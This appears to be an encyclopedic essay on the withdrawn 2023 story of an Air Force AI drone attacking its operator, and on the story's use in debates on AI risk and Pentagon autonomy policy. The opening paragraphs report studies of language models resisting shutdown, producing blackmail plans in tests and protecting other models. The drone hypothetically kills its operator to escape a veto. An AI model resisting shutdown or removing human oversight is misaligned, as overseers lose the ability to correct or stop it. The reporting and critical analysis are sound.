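A study from Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, looks more directly at whether AI models resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

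Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He objects that the study covers a single task in which resistance harmed nobody, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. He cites a Google DeepMind team that eliminated the behaviour in three models by making the instructions clearer.

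That criticism weakens the case for a survival instinct, but the operator story does not depend on one. Hamilton's drone attacks because the operator's refusal keeps it from earning points, and models that keep working on maths problems after a shutdown notice fit the same pattern. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, gives a related warning. It compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on anecdotes and saw human traits too readily. The warning seems to apply to a University of California study of models that act to protect other models. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested "something resembling AI solidarity".

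None of these studies tested a drone, and the systems differ in important ways. A reinforcement-learning drone is given its task only as points, and it must happen to attack its operator during training before it can learn the habit. A language model is given its goal in words and has learned from countless descriptions of people getting rid of obstacles, so it can produce a blackmail plan at the first attempt, largely without needing to discover one by chance. The plan doesn't depend on a score either, because the blackmail test awards no points for blackmail.

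The remedies also differ. A sentence about priorities nearly ended Grok 4's resistance, but a drone that takes in only radar tracks and control signals cannot read one, so its designers would have to change the rewards, the learning method or the rule for firing.

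## How the episode has been used in arguments about AI risk, 2023–2026

Commentators have cited the operator story to argue for very different conclusions, some of which are better supported than others now that Hamilton has withdrawn it. A drone trained to earn points could learn to attack its operator, but only under firing rules that nobody has shown the Air Force uses.

### An example of misalignment

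Several writers saw in the story an older thought experiment, the paperclip maximiser, which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2003. He imagined an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. BroBible's *AI Military Drone Attacks Its Human Operator* presented the drone story as a real event and called it "basically the famous 'paperclip maximizer' theory in real life". Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* prints Hamilton's words beside a passage in which Bostrom argues that such an AI would do better without humans. They might switch it off, he reasons, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paperclips.

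Hamilton's drone does resemble the paperclip maximiser. Neither machine is hostile to people, and in both cases a person's ability to veto the machine's actions lowers the total it is meant to maximise. The drone is also a small-scale example of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and removing whatever interferes with them. BroBible treats the term as another name for the paperclip maximiser, but the idea is broader than that.

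The words "in real life" are the problem, because both cases are imaginary and one thought experiment cannot confirm another. The cases also assume different things about the machine. Bostrom's AI works out that humans are a threat to its plans, which takes a good understanding of the world, whereas a drone could learn to attack its operator through lucky accidents in training. A reader could accept that a drone with a badly designed scoring system might do this and still doubt that a far more capable AI would turn the planet into paperclips.

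Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer who studies military AI at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that she was glad people like Hamilton worried about this sort of scenario, an example of what AI researchers call the alignment problem. Among her first reactions to the story were the thought "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation" and dismay that science-fiction fears were overshadowing it.

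Probasco's point still holds after the retraction because it never depended on the event having happened. One can object that "alignment problem" makes the fault sound more fundamental than it is, since an approval rule would remove this drone's reason to attack. That objection is reasonable for a weapon with one task and one trigger, but less convincing for a system that can act in thousands of ways, because no single rule covers them all.

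### Evidence of hype

Others took the episode as evidence about the public more than about AI. In his WIRED newsletter of 8 June 2023, *The Military AI That Went Rogue (Only It Didn't)*, Knight (2023) called the story "apparently apocryphal" and asked whether such speculation was itself an AI safety risk. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn't* suggested that Hamilton might have watched *The Terminator* a few times too many before the conference. It described public discussion of AI as a muddle of fantasy, Silicon Valley publicity and frightening real technology, which most people could not tell apart.

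Gizmodo added slightly to the confusion by writing that the program "randomly went rogue". In Hamilton's account, the program attacked because of how it was scored, and without that detail there is little in the story worth discussing.

The charge of hype is hard to rebut as a criticism of the press and its readers, but it is much weaker as an argument about AI. Nobody ran the simulation, so neither the story nor the lack of a simulation is evidence about the risk, and researchers had already watched simple programs learn to disable a control on their behaviour. Knight's question can also be taken more literally now that Anthropic's researchers suspect that science fiction contributed to the blackmail in their tests.

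The objection also has a political form, which Spencer Ackerman, in Forever Wars, credits to Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry. In his account, she argues that the control of AI by a few rich companies is a danger now, and that invented *Terminator* scenarios are no reason to ignore it. Ackerman agrees with her about the companies but thinks military AI could do enormous damage even if no such scenario comes true.

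### A warning about what the military buys

Ackerman argues that the Air Force's denial "misses the point". He considers the outcome plausible, whether or not anyone ran a test, given how the Pentagon researches, develops and buys weapons.

Ackerman notes that crews on a mission to suppress enemy air defenses (SEAD) commonly disrupt the enemy's signals before they bomb, and that they value the ability to spot an obstacle and find a way around it. The drone in Hamilton's story does both to its own side. Ackerman concludes that, apart from the choice of victim, the machine did what its makers were trying to get it to do. He therefore calls keeping a human in the loop "window dressing if the machine can push the human out of the loop".

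Ackerman also argues that the Pentagon and its suppliers have financial reasons to keep pursuing military AI whatever a tester tells them, because they present it as a race with China and public funds pay for it. He expects failures more like a self-driving car braking when it should be changing lanes than like Skynet.

Ackerman's account has weak points. He writes that "don't kill the operator" was among the drone's incentives, but Hamilton said the trainers added that penalty only after the first attack. He also describes human control of every lethal decision as the cardinal rule of Pentagon policy. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, a phrase that never appears in it. Most importantly, Ackerman names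 no weapon the Pentagon was buying that had both a veto rule and a score based on kills, and he relies on Hamilton's word for the claim that the outcome is plausible.

Later events have given more support to the part about pressure. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused to drop contract terms that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute shows a buyer pushing against a supplier's limits, though it doesn't make a drone more likely to attack its operator.

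### Reassurance, and Directive 3000.09

Two men with long experience of Pentagon AI policy drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment showed the department "taking safety seriously" by considering hazards before even running a simulation, and that it should increase confidence in the department. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, said that the review process under Directive 3000.09 "would have caught anything like this".

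Horowitz's argument fits poorly with Hamilton's correction, in which he said the scenario came from outside the military. An officer who uses an outsider's idea to warn his colleagues is still taking safety seriously. But one officer's talk is weak evidence about a whole department, particularly when the department first responded by distancing itself from the talk.

Shanahan's claim is easier to check because the rules are public. Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and the Department of Defense issued the version that applied when Hamilton spoke, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), four months before his remarks. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over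 the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that this requirement has lacked a clear definition.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials must verify, among other things, that:

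- the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask the operator;
- operators have clear procedures for switching its functions off;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in ways nobody intended.

Every weapon covered by the directive, whether or not it needs these approvals, must also go through tests that include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", a phrase that fits the drone in Hamilton's story well.

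Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Whether the review would have applied to Hamilton's drone depends on the firing rule. If the drone could fire unless its operator vetoed the strike, it would be choosing its own targets. Hunting SAM sites does not fall under the exemption for defending a base, so the drone would need both approvals. If it could fire only with its operator's approval, it would probably count as semi-autonomous and need neither, but then killing the operator would not help it destroy more targets. Senior officials would therefore review the more dangerous design, which supports Shanahan's position.

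The directive still has gaps. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review based on how their makers *intend* them to work. A drone designed to fire only with approval would therefore skip that review even if a fault could let it fire without approval, and only the ordinary tests could catch the fault before it endangered the operator. The directive lists degraded communications as a cause of failure but does not explicitly require a weapon to hold fire whenever it loses its link. It also does not tell trainers how to score a system that learns. Reviewers would have to think of both issues themselves, though good ones would.

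Outsiders also cannot tell how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported no known case of a weapon going through the senior review under the 2012 directive, and said that a Pentagon official, asked in January 2023 whether any had, would not comment on individual systems. Under the new version, Pentagon officials still repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons when DefenseScoop (2023) asked that autumn. Shanahan may well be right about what the reviewers would catch, but there is no public record of them catching anything.

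### The cover-up theory and a missed chance to answer it

Some people did not believe the denial and thought that the test had taken place but the government did not want everyone to know. Gizmodo called this "frighteningly possible" but added that there was no evidence for it. Shanahan said that for people who already distrusted the military's use of AI, the original story "confirmed their worst fears" and the retraction made no difference.

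Ackerman doubted this possibility, arguing that a drone killing a service member or contractor would be a historic event and that the Air Force could not hide the death for long. His argument is persuasive about a real death, but it doesn't address the likelier suspicion that there was a secret simulation in which nobody was hurt. The better reply to that is that Hamilton told the story at a conference with journalists among the delegates, which would be a strange place to reveal a secret. No public evidence supports the theory that he revealed it by mistake and the Air Force then covered it up, though none could rule it out completely.

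Shanahan called the affair "a lost opportunity" to explain military testing and tell the public "why this is not going to happen in the military". He thought the criticism of Hamilton was unfair because Hamilton was one of the few insiders whose job was to worry about such failures. Probasco also wanted engineers and operators to use the story to explain how they prevent accidents. Instead, when DefenseScoop asked to interview Hamilton, an Air Force spokesperson sent the short statement blaming inaccurate reporting.

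Paul Scharre was more forgiving. He said the department's instinct is often to put up a "defensive shield", which he considers unhelpful, but he could see why it did so over a colonel's imprecise wording. He also recalled the earlier controversy over Project Maven, which uses machine learning to find objects in surveillance footage. Google gave up its part in that project after employees protested. Given that history, people who already suspected concealment were likely to see silence as evidence of it.

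### The story after June 2023

Hamilton continued to speak publicly about AI, and some months later he gave a long interview to the Air Force's own magazine. In his introduction, the interviewer, Eddins, complains that films and social media portray AI as replicated humans who "violently express their angst against their creators", but he does not mention that Hamilton had recently told a widely known story of that kind. The magazine had an AI application summarise the conversation. According to the summary, which does not mention the drone, Hamilton wants the Air Force to develop AI ethically, train its workforce and get separate groups working together.

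In January 2024 Hamilton was still arguing that armed forces should use more autonomy. *AI-enabled Valkyrie drone teases future of US Air Force fleet* (Demarest, 2024) quotes him on flying his own fighter: "I can imagine a world where I have multiple drones." The withdrawn story had evidently not turned him against drones, and he had never offered it as a reason to stop building them.

The most careful retelling was published in the autumn of 2023 by The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military. Stratton and Kehrt open their investigation of Pentagon AI with the drone and its "pesky" operator, give the denial two paragraphs later, then note that Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. They leave out the communication tower and use the story mainly to introduce a drier subject, the difficulty of testing these systems at all. A better-supported but much less memorable warning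 than Hamilton's comes from Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND, who told them that an AI working in a setting it was not trained for "might do completely unintended things".

It is unclear how often people have repeated the story since then, and recent examples are less prominent than those of 2023. The story is missing from some places where one would expect it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) discusses the danger that autonomous weapons pose to American troops but never mentions Hamilton, although the same outlet had published a long article about him three years earlier.

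### Air Force autonomy in 2026

That danger is now a political question because the rules Shanahan relied on are changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year, which puts the policy on a fixed cycle for the first time, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

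Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, and that an enemy might trigger it by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". Hamilton had given a similar warning in London. Shanahan was less reassuring than he had been in 2023. He called speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen". He told Breaking Defense that parts of the directive needed an update but that a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly in three months.

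The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing the existing reviews into law. Its draft, finished on 10 June, would require a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Fact-checkers had no such data to consult in June 2023, and it would help them in future only if outsiders could see it. The draft also gives more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

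The aircraft have advanced well beyond the first flights of 2023. In July 2026 the Air Force and the company Anduril tested the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet, over California. According to the OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch*, the drone found and targeted a digital threat by itself, then launched a real AIM-120 missile under human supervision. The entry adds that a human controlled the firing decision, which sounds more like a rule that a human must approve each launch than one that lets a human veto it.

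The Air Force's public debate is now largely about trust. That same month, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall argued that simulations and exercises would be key to building trust between operators and their drone wingmen (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). In September, Patrick Tucker wrote in *Will airmen trust AI?* (2026) that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions.

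At an Air Force conference that month, Michael Hiatt of the defence company Epirus described a counter-drone system in which humans begin "in the loop" and eventually end up outside it, because an attack may leave only seconds to respond. Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, reports that other speakers worried about enemy AI agents operating without the same oversight. Faster attacks make it less practical to wait for human approval, and the approval rule would have kept Hamilton's operator safe. However, defending against a swarm of drones is very different from a SEAD mission, and the targets are machines.
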